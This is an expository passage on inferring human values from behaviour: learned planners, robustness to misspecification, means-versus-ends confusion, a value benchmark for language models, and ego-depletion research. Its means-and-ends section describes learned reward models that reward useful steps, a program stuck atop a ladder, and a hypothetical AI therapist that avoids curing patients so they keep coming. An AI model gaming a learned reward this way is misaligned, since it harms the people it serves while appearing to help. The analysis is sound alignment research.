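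Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner itself, using a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and returns a policy. They assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. With only that assumption, the observer could still mistake someone who seeks a goal for someone who tries and fails to avoid it, so they added one of two others. In one version, the observer knows the reward function for some of the tasks, learns the planner from those, and then infers the rewards in the rest. In the other, the observer assumes the person is close to optimal, so the network first learns to imitate a perfect planner and then adjusts the planner and the rewards together.

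They tested this on 12 kinds of simulated agent moving around random grids. Six were an optimal agent, naive and sophisticated discounters, a short-sighted agent, and agents that were over- or underconfident about where their moves would take them. The other six were noisy versions of these. They scored each inferred reward function by the reward a perfect planner would earn by pursuing it, as a percentage of the most the planner could earn.

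| What the observer assumed | Average over 12 agents | Optimal agent | Noisy naive discounter |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent is optimal | 67.0 | 87.3 | 52.8 |
| The agent is Boltzmann-rational | 79.7 | 73.9 | 77.3 |
| Rewards are known on some tasks | 89.5 | 86.9 | 98.5 |
| The agent is close to optimal | 86.4 | 88.5 | 75.8 |
| Only that planning is the same across tasks | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| The agent is optimal (exact planner, no network) | 71.9 | 98.1 | 47.7 |

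Learning the planner worked better than assuming Boltzmann rationality, by about 10 points with known rewards and about 7 without them. Shah and colleagues were still disappointed, because they concluded that the loss from the network's crude planning outweighed the benefit of learning the bias. When the agent was optimal, an exact planner recovered 98% of the reward, while the networks recovered less than 89%.

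In the full results, the exact planner beat the learned ones on all six agents without noise, including the biased ones, probably because an agent that eventually reaches the best square reveals where that square is. With noisy agents, the exact planner's score fell as low as 8.7%, so in these grids ignoring noise did far more harm than ignoring bias.

The fifth row of the table shows the impossibility theorem in practice. Without a further assumption, the network predicted an optimal agent's moves on new maps better than any other method, getting 72% correct compared with 64% for the version that started close to optimal. But the rewards it inferred were almost useless, scoring 2.6% for all 12 agents. The identical scores suggest that training barely changed the rewards and fitted only the planner to the behaviour.

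Neither added assumption is safe for a bias that a person can't report. Near-optimality rules out the reversed explanation, but it also makes the observer less likely to find mistakes. If a woman rests on 12 evenings out of 20, an observer who assumes she is near-optimal will lean towards concluding that she prefers to rest, because that makes her look most rational. Known rewards are more promising because they expose a bias without anyone having to name it. If she regularly misses trains that she plainly wants to catch, the observer can learn that she underestimates how long things take. But her problem with the course may be boredom, which her behaviour with trains would not reveal. Shah and colleagues admit that people probably have different biases in different kinds of task.

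Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, removed the planner. They trained a network on examples of behaviour paired with known rewards, so that it learned to predict the rewards directly from the behaviour. It came close to the highest possible score on the test that Shah and colleagues had used, and it worked on simulated robot tasks with badly flawed demonstrations. They also proved that with enough data their method does as well as any method could, provided that the behaviour it later interprets comes from the same source as the training examples. Nobody needs to have identified the bias, as long as it stays the same. Training examples are hard to get for real people, because somebody must first find out what those people wanted.

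### How a mistake can reveal more than a good choice

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* that an irrational person's values are often easier to infer from behaviour than a perfectly rational person's, if the observer knows exactly how the irrational person errs.

In one of their grids, a large reward worth 4 lies far away and a small one lies close by. The observer does not know whether the small reward is worth 1 or nothing. A rational agent walks to the large reward in both cases, so the observer learns nothing about the small one. A short-sighted agent, who looks just five steps ahead, takes the small reward only if it is worth 1. If the observer knows that she is short-sighted, one walk is enough to work out the small reward's value. Her behaviour is more informative than the rational agent's because it depends more on that value.

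The same holds for random error. A perfectly rational chooser always takes the better of two options, whether the difference is 0.5 or 3. A Boltzmann chooser with β = 1 takes it 62% of the time in the first case and 95% in the second, so an observer who knows β and sees enough choices can tell how much better it is. Chan and colleagues prove that in some cases an observer can identify the reward function completely from a Boltzmann chooser's choices but learn nothing about it from a rational chooser's.

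To see how common this is, they simulated eight kinds of irrationality in 20 small random environments. Seven of them, at some strength, made inference better than rational behaviour did, though many other strengths made it worse. The exception was an uneven response to gains and losses. They then simulated a driver merging into traffic, with four candidate reward functions. A driver who looked seven steps ahead merged the same way under all four, so the observer learned almost nothing. If she looked only three steps ahead, a strong enough wish for speed made her leave the road to overtake, and the observer gained about half the information needed to identify her reward function.

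This work makes the strongest assumption of all, that the observer already knows the planner. An observer who wrongly took a biased agent for a Boltzmann chooser could do worse than one who ignored the behaviour, although an observer who knew the kind of bias but not its exact strength often did better. Chan and colleagues used only simulated agents because checking an inference against people's own accounts of their reward functions would mean trusting reports that might suffer from the same biases. An observer can therefore benefit from hidden biases too, but only after learning about them in some other way.

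### From simulated agents to people

Evans and colleagues, Shah and colleagues, and Chan and colleagues all inferred the values of simulated agents, and some later work still relies on them. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) infer from a driver's actions what she fails to pay attention to, which she could hardly report. They tested the method on artificial drivers in traffic situations recorded on real roads.

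In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) studied an observer who watches someone still learning to act well. They assume either that the learner's average losses shrink towards zero or that her choices approach a Boltzmann pattern. They prove that the observer can then recover her preferences with some methods, and that no such guarantee is possible in other cases. Both assumptions allow for biases that practice removes, whether or not the learner can name them, but not for biases that persist.

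Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, studied 52 people in a simulated street-crossing task and 47 in a driving task. Their method infers a reward function together with how far ahead people look, which can change from moment to moment. It predicted 64.7% of actions in the crossing task and 71.8% in the driving task, compared with 54.9% and 62.9% for a standard method. To separate foresight from reward, Kim and colleagues assume that the same reward applies however far ahead a person looks. Better predictions cannot confirm this assumption, because a different division between reward and foresight might predict just as well. Their measures of foresight also correlated with questionnaire answers about anxiety and impulsive action, which are useful evidence from outside the task but rely on self-report.

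### Recovering social motives

Some hidden motives concern other people. Someone who gives money away may be generous, may feel guilty about having more, or may not care much either way. Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, built a Bayesian model that estimates such motives from choices between two ways of paying two people. In its basic form, an outcome that pays the chooser x and the other person y is worth

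U = S·x + A·y − E·max(y − x, 0) − G·max(x − y, 0).

S is the weight on the chooser's own payoff, and A is the weight on the other person's. E (envy) is her dislike of getting less than the other person, and G (guilt) is her dislike of getting more. A Boltzmann rule converts the worth of each option to her into the probability that she chooses it. The observer updates its probabilities for the weights after each choice.

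Many earlier experiments asked people to divide a fixed sum. When a richer person gives some away, she both helps the other person and narrows the gap, so researchers cannot separate A from G using that choice. Stanley and colleagues instead varied the payoffs at random. If someone must choose between 3 for each player, or 3 for herself and 5 for the other, the second option is worth 2A − 2E more to her. Choosing it suggests that her generosity outweighs her envy.

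In simulations, the generosity inferred from an artificial chooser's 24 choices correlated at 0.89 with its true generosity. These choosers followed the model's formula, so the result shows only that the method works on people who fit the formula. Stanley and colleagues then had 83 people predict the choices of four artificial players, and compared how well different models fitted these predictions, with lower scores meaning a better fit. Their own model scored 5,811, while the best of more than 15,000 models that sort players into a few types, such as selfish or competitive, scored about 8,470. This is evidence about how people infer each other's motives, but it doesn't show whether those inferences are correct.

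When 73 students played each other, most gave a stranger's payoff positive weight but weighted their own about nine times as much. They also disliked being ahead more than being behind, the opposite of what economists usually find.

The model can estimate motives that a person would not admit, because it does not rely on what she says about them. It avoids the theorem's conclusion by assuming that every consistent pattern in her choices is a motive and that only random variation is error. One of the artificial players always chose the option with the lower payoff for itself, and the model estimated that this player placed a negative weight on its own payoff. The estimate would be the same for a person who made those choices because she had misread the screen.

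Stanley and colleagues also leave out reputation, self-image and returning favours to isolate preferences about who gets what. The father who drives his daughter to tennis tournaments for the other parents' admiration has the kind of motive they exclude. A model like theirs has no term for admiration, so it would probably count what he spends on her as generosity.

### Language models as models of human choice

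A large language model trained on human behaviour might capture biases that a short list leaves out. But ordinary language models are unreliable stand-ins for people. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) reports that models available at the time, such as GPT-4o, beat people at a card-gambling test, learning faster and choosing less randomly. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) warns that language models' resemblance to people may be superficial.

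Language models can also describe their own preferences inaccurately. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates several models' preferences from their answers to questions, then uses these estimates to predict their choices in the final round of a game, when there are no later rounds to plan for. All of the models earned more for themselves than their answers had implied.

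Further training on human choices makes a language model behave more like people. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) notes that models trained this way sometimes match traditional psychological models. The best-known example is Centaur. According to *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), its makers further trained Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on written records of 160 psychology experiments, and they present the result as a candidate for a unified theory of the mind.

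*Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that Centaur models behaviour without proposing a mechanism for the thinking behind it, and that Centaur could probably fit any sufficiently regular data, human or not. This objection is important for inferring values because the impossibility theorem applies even to an observer who can predict everything a person does.

Such a model could still help if it were trained on people whose goal is known. Experimenters often pay people for points, so the participants' goal is fairly clear, and a model trained on these records might learn how people typically fall short of it. When someone's goal is unknown, an observer could then look for the goal that would lead the model to predict that person's behaviour. This would be Shah and colleagues' known-rewards method on a much larger scale, and it would again depend on people making the same mistakes in everyday life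 as in a paid experiment.

A model like Centaur has an advantage with biases that people can't report, because it learns from choices, whether or not anyone has noticed the bias. If it were trained on enough shoppers' choices, it could predict that shoppers will favour the right-hand pair of stockings. But it would predict a preference for softer stockings in the same way, so somebody would still have to decide which of the two is a mistake.

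## What a slightly wrong model of the chooser costs

No model of how people choose is exact, and researchers can distinguish real people's behaviour from behaviour generated by the standard models. Better psychology can reduce this mismatch, called misspecification, but will probably never remove it. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), misspecification may be manageable if a mostly accurate model gives a mostly accurate reward function, but it may be insurmountable in practice if a slight error in the model can produce a large error in the reward function.

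### When a model counts as robust

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, turn this into a mathematical question. The observer assumes that the person's planner is f, but it is really g. If her true reward function is R*, the observer sees the policy g(R*) and looks for a reward function R that would have produced it under the assumed planner, so that f(R) = g(R*). Let d(R₁, R₂) measure how far apart two reward functions are. Then f is ε-robust to misspecification with g if four conditions hold for all the reward functions under consideration:

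1. If f(R₁) = g(R₂), then d(R₁, R₂) ≤ ε.
2. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), then d(R₁, R₂) ≤ ε.
3. f can produce every policy that g can produce.
4. f and g are not the same.

The first condition is the most important. It guarantees that the inferred reward function lies within ε of the true one, whatever the person values. The second requires the same accuracy when the model is right, which excludes cases where the observer succeeds only because g happens not to produce behaviour that f assigns to reward functions more than ε apart. The third means that the observer never sees behaviour that is impossible under its model. The fourth only ensures that the model is misspecified.

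*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), by the same two researchers, used an all-or-nothing definition, in which an inferred reward function was either equivalent to the true one or not. The later definition can distinguish small errors from large ones, but only with a sensible choice of d.

### Why ordinary distance misleads

Ordinary distance, the obvious choice, is a poor measure of whether two reward functions lead to the same behaviour. It treats the rewards as coordinates and measures the straight line between two points. If one reward function gives 1 for studying and 0 for resting, and another gives 100 and 0, they are 99 apart, yet an assistant would do the same thing under both. If one gives 0.01 for studying and 0 for resting, and another gives 0 and 0.01, they are only 0.014 apart, but the assistant would do opposite things under them.

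Skalse and Abate instead use a measure called STARC, which compares how two reward functions rank policies. It first removes differences that cannot affect the ranking. These include reward shaping, and shifts of reward between the possible outcomes of an action that leave its average reward unchanged. Of all the reward functions that differ from R only in these ways, it takes the smallest and divides it by its length to give a standard version, s(R). The distance is then

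d(R₁, R₂) = ½ ‖s(R₁) − s(R₂)‖,

where the bars stand for ordinary distance. The result is 0 if the two functions rank all policies alike and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Almost all pairs come out near 0.5, which indicates that the two rankings have little to do with each other. In the examples above, the first pair has a distance of 0 and the second a distance of 1.

When an assistant pursues one reward function and the person holds another, worst-case regret is low if and only if the STARC distance between the two functions is small. Regret here is the person's loss as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies.

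### Small errors in the observed policy

An observer who uses the Boltzmann model can be wrong about the rationality parameter β by any amount without harm, provided that β is positive. The example of the woman on the evening course showed why, since changing β changed the size of her estimate of −0.41 but never its sign. More generally, Skalse and Abate prove that a Boltzmann observer is safe exactly when the person acts like a Boltzmann chooser whose reward function differs slightly from her real one.

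Errors in the observed policy are more troublesome, and an observer who can count only a limited number of evenings cannot avoid them. Suppose the woman studies on 49% of evenings in the long run, but on 51% of the evenings in the observer's sample. With β = 1, the inferred value of studying over resting moves from −0.04 to +0.04. This change is small in ordinary distance, but it reverses the order, so the STARC distance is 1. Skalse and Abate prove that no continuous model can guarantee any ε below 1, however small the error in the policy. A model is continuous if slightly different rewards lead to slightly different policies, as they do in the Boltzmann and maximum causal entropy models.

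Excluding reward functions with very small numbers does not help. If the true rewards are 10 for studying and 10.04 for resting, an observer could still infer the reverse.

The result is less alarming for someone who is almost indifferent. If resting is worth only 0.04 more to her, bad advice makes her only 0.04 worse off each evening, and STARC counts this as the largest possible error only because the difference was so small. But people who make a lot of mistakes also split their choices almost evenly. If her β were 0.01, the same 49% would mean that resting was worth 4 more to her, and getting the sign wrong would do real harm.

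### A wrong discount rate

An observer must also assume how steeply the person discounts the future, and economists' estimates of this rate vary widely. Skalse and Abate prove that if the assumed discount factor γ differs at all from the true one, none of the standard models can guarantee that the inferred reward function is within any distance ε below 0.5 of the true one. Two unrelated reward functions are typically about 0.5 apart, so a guarantee of 0.5 would be almost useless.

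Suppose the woman's true discount factor is 0.95 per evening, but the observer assumes it is 0.97. As before, the tedium of an evening of study counts 0.91 against it. The progress she makes benefits her 20 evenings later, and that benefit is worth 0.5 to her tonight. The observer knows both of these values. The college now offers a short course in which the same progress benefits her after only 5 evenings.

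| | True factor, 0.95 | Assumed factor, 0.97 |
|---|---|---|
| Progress when it pays off (0.5/γ²⁰) | 1.39 | 0.92 |
| The same progress seen from 5 evenings away (0.5/γ¹⁵) | 1.08 | 0.79 |
| After subtracting the tedium | +0.17 | −0.12 |

She would rather study for the short course than rest, but the observer concludes the opposite and advises her against it. It would not have made this mistake about the original course. When an assistant uses the same wrong rate to infer values and to plan, the two errors cancel out in the situation it has already observed. They no longer cancel out if the timing changes or the assistant plans with a different rate.

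A difference of 0.02 was enough here because the numbers were close. Skalse and Abate show that no difference is small enough to be safe by imagining a person who can take either a direct route or a two-step detour. They raise the reward for the first step of the detour by γx and lower the reward for the second by x. A person who discounts by γ behaves exactly as before, because the two changes cancel. At another rate, γ′, the changes add up to (γ − γ′)x, which outweighs everything else if x is large enough. With rates of 0.97 and 0.95 and x = 100, the total is 2.

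But x = 100 describes someone who gains 97 at once and loses 100 a step later, and few people's values contain huge gains and losses that so nearly cancel. The definition of robustness covers the worst case, so a single strange pair of reward functions is enough to make a model fail it. Skalse and Abate acknowledge this and suggest restricting the analysis to a set of likely reward functions. A model that is robust within that set will probably give a good answer, as long as the set contains what the person really values. They leave open whether a similar theorem holds for people who discount hyperbolically.

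The same weakness appears when the observer is wrong about what the person expects her actions to do. In one of their examples, two reward functions lead to the same behaviour on a slippery floor, where steps often go astray, but favour opposite directions on a firm one. If a person believes the floor is slippery and the observer assumes she knows it is firm, her behaviour cannot show which way she wants to go.

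### A more hopeful result

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) also found that small, carefully chosen biases can cause very large errors in the inferred reward function. But they identified conditions under which this error is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person, so that improving the model reliably improves the inferred reward function.

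They assume that a single reward function fits the data best. Many of their results also need strong log-concavity. If the quality of fit is a hill over the possible reward functions, with the best one under the summit, strong log-concavity requires the hill to curve downwards at some minimum rate in every direction. A small error in the model then tilts the hill a little and moves the summit only slightly.

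When the only unknown is how much the woman values studying over resting, small recording errors near her actual habits cause roughly proportional errors in the estimate. If the observer records her studying on 42% of evenings instead of 40%, the estimate moves from −0.41 to −0.32, and at 44% it moves to −0.24. But if the observer also wants to know how much of the −0.41 is tedium and how much is progress, every division fits equally well, so the data cannot show which is right.

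Skalse and Abate object that ridges of this kind are normal in inverse reinforcement learning, and that Hong and colleagues do not establish whether strong log-concavity usually holds. The two analyses also measure error differently. A move from −0.04 to +0.04 is trivial in the ordinary distance that Hong and colleagues use, but it is the largest possible error under STARC. The theorems therefore do not contradict each other. An observer who needs only a few weights, and has seen the person in varied situations, may come close to meeting Hong and colleagues' conditions. An observer who wants to know why the person acts as she does is more likely to face a ridge.

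### Treating means as ends

The model of the chooser can also be wrong about someone who makes no mistakes, because people choose with the future in mind. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, describe Alice, who picks vegetables over ice cream. If she enjoys vegetables, her assistant should cook them more often, but if she dislikes them and eats them for her health, it should look for a healthier ice cream.

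The usual way of training a reward model cannot tell these apart. It assumes that people compare two short records of behaviour by the rewards that occur within them. People plausibly also consider where each record leaves off, and prefer the one that promises more later. Marklund and colleagues prove what happens if people judge like this and the learner sees unlimited comparisons of single steps, enough to link all the situations. The learned reward for each situation then equals the total reward a person expects from there on, apart from a constant. The learner has mistaken everything useful for something people value for its own sake. With longer records, it learns a mixture,

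r̂ = (1 − w) r + w V,

where r is the true reward, V is the expected future reward, and w, between 0 and 1, is the degree of confusion.

Rewarding useful steps can go badly wrong, even though they lead to what the person wants. Marklund and colleagues show this with a three-state example, which we can apply to the evening course. An ordinary day has a reward of 0 and a 1% chance that a place on a course comes up. A day of revision has a reward of -1. If the woman then takes the exam, she receives a reward of 100 and goes back to ordinary days. Her best plan is to revise for a day, take the exam and wait for the next place, which gives her an average reward of about 0.97 a day.

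Suppose the learned reward function is right about everything except revision, which it scores at +5 instead of −1. Revising for ever would then score 5 a day, while the best plan would score only about 1.03. An assistant that maximised this function would keep her revising and never let her take the exam, so she would actually get −1 a day, the lowest average possible. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of confusion, however slight, leads to this outcome if the final goal is valuable enough and the chances to reach it are rare enough.

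The problem arises in the example because the person can reach the real goal only occasionally, and she can repeat a useful but unrewarding step as often as she likes. A learner that mistakes means for ends adds the score for that step every day. Ordinary reward shaping avoids this because its additions cancel out, so staying put earns nothing extra.

The theorem covers only this small example, and Marklund and colleagues expect real reward models to mix means and ends less neatly. The best evidence that the problem occurs in practice comes from Atari games, on which Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained programs in 2018 using learned reward functions. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to pass a ladder to fetch a key, but the program climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder, trained on professionals' transcripts.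 The therapist might keep persuading patients to resist a compulsion for one minute and never build up to longer periods, because a cured patient would stop coming.

Asking people which of their goals are means to other goals will not always help. The man who walked home past the market sincerely gave the wrong answer, and nobody could tell whether he valued the walk itself or the company until the market closed.

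### The Deep Value Benchmark

*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested language models by separating features of the options that had always appeared together. In one example, a patient always picks doctors who take time to explain treatments, and these doctors all happen to be in family medicine. An assistant that learned what she cares about would recommend any doctor who explains things well, but one that learned to match the specialty would recommend only family doctors.

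In the test, a language model reads about an invented user's choices between AI assistants. For example, the user might always choose an assistant that avoids harm and writes formally over one that puts justice first and writes informally. The model then predicts whether the user would choose a formal assistant that puts justice first or an informal one that avoids harm. The score is the share of predictions that follow the value instead of the surface feature, so random guessing would score 0.50.

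The values were six moral duties adapted from the philosopher W. D. Ross and five social values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. Ashkinaze and colleagues had people rate candidate surface features and kept 20 that the raters found shallow, neutral and widely applicable. They combined values, features and settings such as healthcare and finance in 400 ways, showed each model 5, 20 or 40 of the user's choices, and asked ten test questions each time.

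Nine models from Google, OpenAI and Meta scored 0.30 on average, and all scored below chance. Scores ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 mini to 0.40 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones overall, and showing more choices made almost no difference. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered the average to 0.25, apparently because their reasoning focused on the surface features. Telling them to follow the underlying value raised it only to 0.33. The score also varied with the value the user cared about most, reaching 0.51 for tradition.

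The value and the surface feature explained the user's earlier choices equally well, so these scores do not show that the models misread the evidence. Predicting that the user will follow the value requires assuming that people care more about avoiding harm than about formal writing. That assumption is reasonable, but it has to come from outside the data. The scores show that the models usually made the less sensible assumption by default.

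Ashkinaze and colleagues call their design a worst case, because values and surface features rarely coincide perfectly in real life. They also had the questions checked by people who had been told what the user valued. Those people predicted the value-based choice in 91% of 200 trials, but because they had this information, their result is not comparable with the models' 0.30. The nine models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do better.

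### Keeping every reward function that fits

An observer that distrusts its model can refuse to pick one answer and keep the whole set of reward functions that fit what it has seen, called the feasible set. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that most existing methods choose a reward function from this set more or less arbitrarily and then act as if it were the true one. They recommend choosing whatever does least harm in the worst case:

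choose x to minimise the largest L(r, x) over all r in the feasible set,

where L(r, x) is the loss from choosing x if r is the true reward function.

They illustrate this with a simulated driver who values passing a ball at 0.7, a square at 0.1 and a triangle at 0.2. The observer gets six pieces of evidence about her preferences and has to estimate how much she prefers always steering right to always steering left. The true answer is 0.39. The reward functions in the feasible set give answers from −0.62 to 1.02, so the cautious estimate is the midpoint, 0.20. The observer then knows the error is at most 0.82, half the 1.64 possible with an arbitrary pick from the set. But the range includes zero, so the observer still cannot tell which way she prefers to steer.

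More evidence shrinks the feasible set, even if it comes from people who choose badly. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) combines records from several imperfect people who share a goal. The observer needs an upper limit on how much reward each person loses compared with the best policy, and keeps only the reward functions under which everyone stays within their limit. The method needs no model of why people err, and if the people vary enough, it can recover the right set even when none of their policies is close to the best.

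The limits have to be right, though. The woman studies on 40% of evenings. If studying is worth D more to her than resting, she loses an average of 0.6D per evening by not always studying. If resting is worth more, she loses an average of 0.4 times the difference by not always resting. If the limit on her average loss is 0.3, D can be anywhere from −0.75 to +0.50. If the limit is 0.2, D must be between −0.50 and +0.33, so the observer would wrongly rule out a true value of +0.50. The observer cannot tell from her evenings which limit is correct, because that depends on how many of them were mistakes.

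Suppose an assistant accepts the limit of 0.3 and plans study on a share q of her evenings. If D is +0.50, its regret is 0.50(1 − q), and if D is −0.75, its regret is 0.75q. The most cautious assistant minimises the larger of the two, which is smallest when they are equal, at q = 0.4. It would therefore have her study on 40% of evenings, as she already does. The answer is the same for any limit, because copying her is the only plan certain to lose no more than she does. Lazzati and Metelli note that many methods for imitating people can be seen as applying this caution. This caution protects the woman from an assistant that has misunderstood her, but it does not help her if she does want to finish the course.

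## Effort, fatigue and bodily need as hidden influences

The most cautious assistant copies the woman's rate of study, 8 evenings in 20, because it treats all 20 evenings as the same situation. But she comes home from work fresh on some days and exhausted on others. Fatigue, like hunger and thirst, is a hidden inner state, meaning a condition that changes behaviour but that the observer, and perhaps the person, does not track. An observer who ignores these states may mistake the effect of a hard day's work for a fact about her values.

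### Influences missing from people's reasons

People usually know when they are tired or hungry, but they can easily miss how this affects their choices, because it changes how the options seem to them. A student who stops reading at the end of a hard day and says the chapter bored her may be describing her experience correctly, but she has left out that tiredness made the chapter seem duller.

In 2010 Wouter Kool and colleagues had people choose repeatedly between two decks of cards that posed simple questions. In one deck the type of question changed more often, which takes more mental effort. People came to favour the easier deck, whether or not they noticed the difference. Hunger can work in a similar way. In 1998 Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen asked office workers to choose a snack to receive a week later. Workers who were hungry when they chose picked unhealthy snacks more often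 than those who had just eaten, although that day's hunger had no bearing on what they would want the following week.

The most famous example, a study of Israeli parole judges, is much weaker evidence. In 2011 Shai Danziger and colleagues reported that the judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session and almost none just before a meal break. No judge would give hunger as a reason for refusing parole. But critics pointed out that prisoners without lawyers, who usually lose, tended to come last before a break. Successful cases also took longer, and judges may have avoided starting long cases when a break was near. Hunger may therefore explain little of the pattern. Comparing the woman's tired evenings with her fresh ones carries the same risk, because the evenings may differ in ways other than fatigue.

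### Willpower as a store that runs down

Roy Baumeister and colleagues proposed in 1998 that self-control draws on a limited store, so using it on one task leaves less for the next. They called this ego depletion. In their best-known experiment, hungry students sat in front of fresh chocolate cookies and a bowl of radishes. Those allowed only radishes gave up on an unsolvable puzzle after about 8 minutes, while those who could eat the cookies lasted about 19. If the theory is right, a heavy working day uses up the self-control the woman needs for studying, and her evenings on the sofa are weak evidence of what she wants.

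Many similar experiments followed, and in 2010 Martin Hagger and colleagues estimated the average effect at 0.62 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen depleted person does worse than a randomly chosen rested person about 67% of the time, compared with 50% if depletion had no effect. Hagger then led a replication in 23 laboratories with 2,141 people. *A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect*, published in 2016, reported an average effect of 0.04 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.15.

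Baumeister and his collaborator Kathleen Vohs did not accept this as a fair test. In a statement quoted in Discover's *The End of Ego Depletion Theory*, they said they had approved the task under time pressure because nobody had a workable alternative. They promised their own replication, using tasks that really involved self-control.

Vohs led that replication, which tested 3,531 people in 36 laboratories (Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues, 2021, *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect*). Each laboratory used one of two procedures. In 20 laboratories, participants crossed out every letter "e" on a page. On a second page, half of them continued as before and the other half followed a harder rule that depended on nearby vowels. The researchers then timed how long everyone persisted with line-tracing puzzles, most of which were impossible. In the other 16 laboratories,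 participants wrote a story about a recent trip, and half of them had to avoid words containing "a" or "n". All of them then answered questions that required careful estimation, such as how many seeds a watermelon has.

The average effect was 0.06, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.14. An effect of 0.06 means that a depleted person does worse than a non-depleted person about 52% of the time. The data were 4.4 times more likely if depletion had no effect than if it had an effect of around 0.30, the size the team expected. There may still be a very small effect. Vohs and colleagues had excluded 30% of participants under rules fixed in advance, and when they included everyone, the effect was 0.08 and statistically significant. *A Multilab Replication of the Ego Depletion Effect* (2021), which used different tasks in 12 laboratories with 1,775 people, also found a small but significant effect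 of 0.10, or 0.16 after excluding participants who might have answered at random.

On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the effort of the harder tasks at 4.5 on average, compared with 2.6 for the easy versions, and their tiredness at 3.3 compared with 2.9. They reported being just as motivated, and they did almost as well on the next task. So a person can sincerely report feeling more tired when her behaviour has hardly changed. An observer can learn something by asking the woman how tired she is, but cannot assume that her tiredness explains what she did.

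These results are strong evidence against the idea that using self-control for a few minutes noticeably weakens it for the next few. They are much weaker evidence about a whole working day, because the demanding tasks lasted only 5 to 8 minutes. In 2022 Antonius Wiehler and colleagues had people do mental tasks for more than six hours. People given the harder version increasingly chose smaller, immediate sums of money over larger, later ones, while people given the easier version did not. The study was small, but its tasks lasted about as long as a working day, which is closer to the woman's situation.

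### Effort as a cost

Robert Kurzban and colleagues argued in 2013 that the feeling of effort signals an opportunity cost, rather than the depletion of a mental resource. The mental systems that hold information in mind and resist distraction can serve only a few tasks at once, so using them for one task means giving up the value of the best alternative. On this account, studying feels harder with a phone on the desk because the phone offers something else to do.

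This theory implies that a better reward should keep tired people working without rest. Some experiments found this, but they were small and came from the same literature as the depletion effects that later shrank. The theory also implies that a heavy day makes the sofa and the phone more attractive, since both are there every evening, but it does little to explain how.

Amitai Shenhav, Matthew Botvinick and Jonathan Cohen offered a more general theory in the same year, the expected value of control. Control here means the mental effort of keeping to a task. They propose that the brain weighs up what each amount of control, c, would achieve in the current situation, s:

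EVC(c, s) = Σ P(outcome | c, s) × V(outcome) − cost(c).

The sum runs over the possible outcomes, V is the value of each, and the brain picks the amount of control with the highest total. Suppose that on a light day, concentrating gives the woman a 90% chance of a useful evening worth 2 to her, and the effort subtracts 1. The total is 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8, so she studies. A heavy day could change this calculation in several ways.

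| What the heavy day changes | Chance of a useful evening | Worth of a useful evening | Cost of concentrating | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.9 | 2 | 1 | +0.8 |
| Concentrating costs more | 0.9 | 2 | 2 | −0.2 |
| Concentrating achieves less | 0.4 | 2 | 1 | −0.2 |
| Progress matters less to her | 0.9 | 0.89 | 1 | −0.2 |

She rests in each of the last three cases, but how much she cares about the course has changed only in the last. The behaviour of Kool's card players suggests that she could weigh effort this way without knowing it. The theory has survived better than the idea of a store of willpower, partly because it is more flexible. It can explain almost any pattern of effort after the fact, unless researchers measure the chances and costs separately.

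### Reward as movement towards a set point

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, start from the body. Each quantity that the body regulates, such as temperature or blood sugar, has a set point. If hᵢ is the present level of quantity i and hᵢ* is its set point, an animal's drive is

D(H) = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m),

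where H stands for all the levels together, and n and m are constants that control how sharply drive grows with distance. If an outcome changes the levels by K, its reward is the fall in drive,

r(H, K) = D(H) − D(H + K).

With n = 4 and m = 2, if an animal is 4 units short of energy, a meal that supplies 2 units lowers its drive from 16 to 4, a reward of 12. If the animal is only 2 units short, the same meal gives a reward of 4. If it is also 2 units short of water, the reward falls to 1.66, because thirst reduces the reward of everything that does not quench it. As evidence for these two effects, Keramati and Gutkin cite findings that rats work harder for food when they are hungrier and that animals that lack calcium lose some of their appetite for phosphorus.

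Keramati and Gutkin prove that an animal that maximises these rewards also keeps its body as close as possible to the set point over time, provided that it discounts the future. A short calculation in separate time steps shows why. With a discount factor γ, the rewards add up to

D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …),

where D₀ is the starting drive and D₁, D₂ and so on are the drives that follow. The animal cannot change D₀, so it gets the highest total by keeping the later drives low. Without discounting, all the steps in between cancel, as they do in reward shaping, and an animal could let itself come close to starving as long as it recovered by the end. The formula also shows that behaviour cannot reveal whether an animal finds it rewarding to approach the set point or unpleasant to be away from it.

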